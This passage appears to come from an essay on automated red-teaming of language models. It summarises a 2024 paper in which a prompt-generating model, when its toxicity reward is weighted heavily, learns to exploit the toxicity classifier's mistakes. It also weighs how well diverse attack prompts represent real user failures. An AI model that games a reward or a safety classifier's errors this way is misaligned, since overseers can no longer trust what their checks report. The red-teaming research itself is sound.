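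*Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) reports that when the toxicity score is weighted too heavily, the model can start to write prompts that exploit the toxicity classifier's mistakes and are very improbable under the reference model. The paper's remedy is to collect high-scoring prompts during this training, then train the original language model to imitate them. Because the final model learns from the collected prompts, the proportions in which it generates prompts may not match those the reward specified.

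A varied set of prompts is not necessarily representative. For example, it could cover a hundred kinds of failure evenly when most users would only ever encounter three of them. Nobody seems to have measured how much the prompts from these methods differ from the failing prompts that users naturally send. This would require a large random sample of real conversations with reliable judgements of which answers were harmful, and for a well-trained model those failures may be too rare to collect by filtering.
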